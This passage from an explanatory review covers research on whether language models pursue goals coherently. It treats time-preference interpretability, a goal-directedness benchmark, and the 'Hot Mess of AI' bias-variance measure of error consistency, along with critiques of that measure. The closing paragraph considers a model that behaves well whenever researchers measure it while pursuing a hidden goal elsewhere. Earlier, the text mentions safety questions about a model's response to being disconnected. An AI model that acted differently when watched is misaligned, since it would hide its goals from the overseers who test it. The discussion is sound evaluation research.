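They also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and found a group of components, mostly in its middle and upper layers, that affect its choices about time. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. This is some evidence that the preference is stored inside the model and is not just a summary of its answers. But the same model got the deadline questions right only half the time, so a model can have a preference that researchers can locate and adjust without pursuing a goal competently.

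### Using one's abilities for a given goal

In most commercial uses, AI agents pursue a goal that someone else supplies. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI use their abilities to achieve such a goal. A low score may only mean that the task is too hard, so the researchers used subtasks to work out what each model could do and compared that with what it did in the full task. For example, a model fails to use its abilities if it can reliably spot the better of two reports when asked, but reads only the first when it has to write a summary. Most of the models fell short in this way on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information.

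This measure captures how fully a model pursues a goal, whereas a utility function fitted to its answers describes only which outcomes it picks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds an internal test. A language model navigates to a goal on grids that vary in size and number of obstacles, and the researchers check whether they can read information about the goal from its internal activity before and after it reasons. Such a test could help when an agent fails, because behaviour alone may not show whether it lost track of the goal or couldn't find the way.

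### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

When a model fails to do what people want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no consistent goal at all. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and that a failing AI system might therefore be a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running the same model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

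error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and close to 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

Take two coding agents whose work has to pass ten tests. The first always passes the same eight tests and always fails the other two. The second passes each test in 80 per cent of its runs. For each test, bias² is the square of the average failure rate, and variance is the average squared distance between a result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and the pass rate. Averaged over the ten tests, this gives:

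| Agent | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Passes each test 80% of the time | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

Both agents fail a fifth of the tests, but someone who knew the first agent's record could predict which ones.

Error-incoherence has little to do with the axioms of expected utility theory. It is measured by comparing a model's results with a target chosen by the researchers, while the axioms concern how an agent's preferences relate to one another. The coffee drinker who makes the same three losing swaps every morning has cyclic preferences, which violate the axioms, but no variance. An expected utility maximiser playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random may choose differently every time without violating any axiom.

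Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (MMLU and GPQA), software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the exams, they used a version of the formula that applies to probabilities.

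Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared runs on the same question. Longer-than-usual runs were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that this may be due to the questions. A short argument might lead to only one or two of the four answers, while a long one could lead to any of them, whichever model is reasoning.

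Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy exam questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a broadly similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent with size, even on the hardest questions. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they got closer to the right target faster than they became reliable at reaching it.

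Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent, except with Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. With a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging is harder to use when an agent takes actions that are difficult to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

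### What inconsistent errors say about future systems

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI system is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry about systems that consistently pursue a goal because developers rewarded the wrong thing.

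*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, disputes this inference. It points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never made a mistake, and that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

If an agent passes a single coding test with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore p, the pass rate. An agent whose pass rate rises from 20 to 80 per cent becomes much more useful, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. So a rise in error-incoherence as models improve does not show that they are getting worse at pursuing goals.

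In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The team revised its blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein defended the main idea, arguing that it makes sense to measure what kind of error remains because developers work hard to reduce a model's total error, but not to change how that error divides into bias and variance. In his view, the model with a tiny bias would be reassuring, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies of the model and over time.

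This is a fair reply for errors that show up in the tests. But a model that behaved well whenever researchers measured it, and pursued another goal elsewhere, could have very little bias in their data. Sohl-Dickstein counts such a model as a case of high bias, since it would consistently produce results people did not want. Its behaviour as a whole would be biased in this sense, but researchers can only calculate bias for tasks where they know the right answer and can see what the model does. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited for hidden or open-ended goals.
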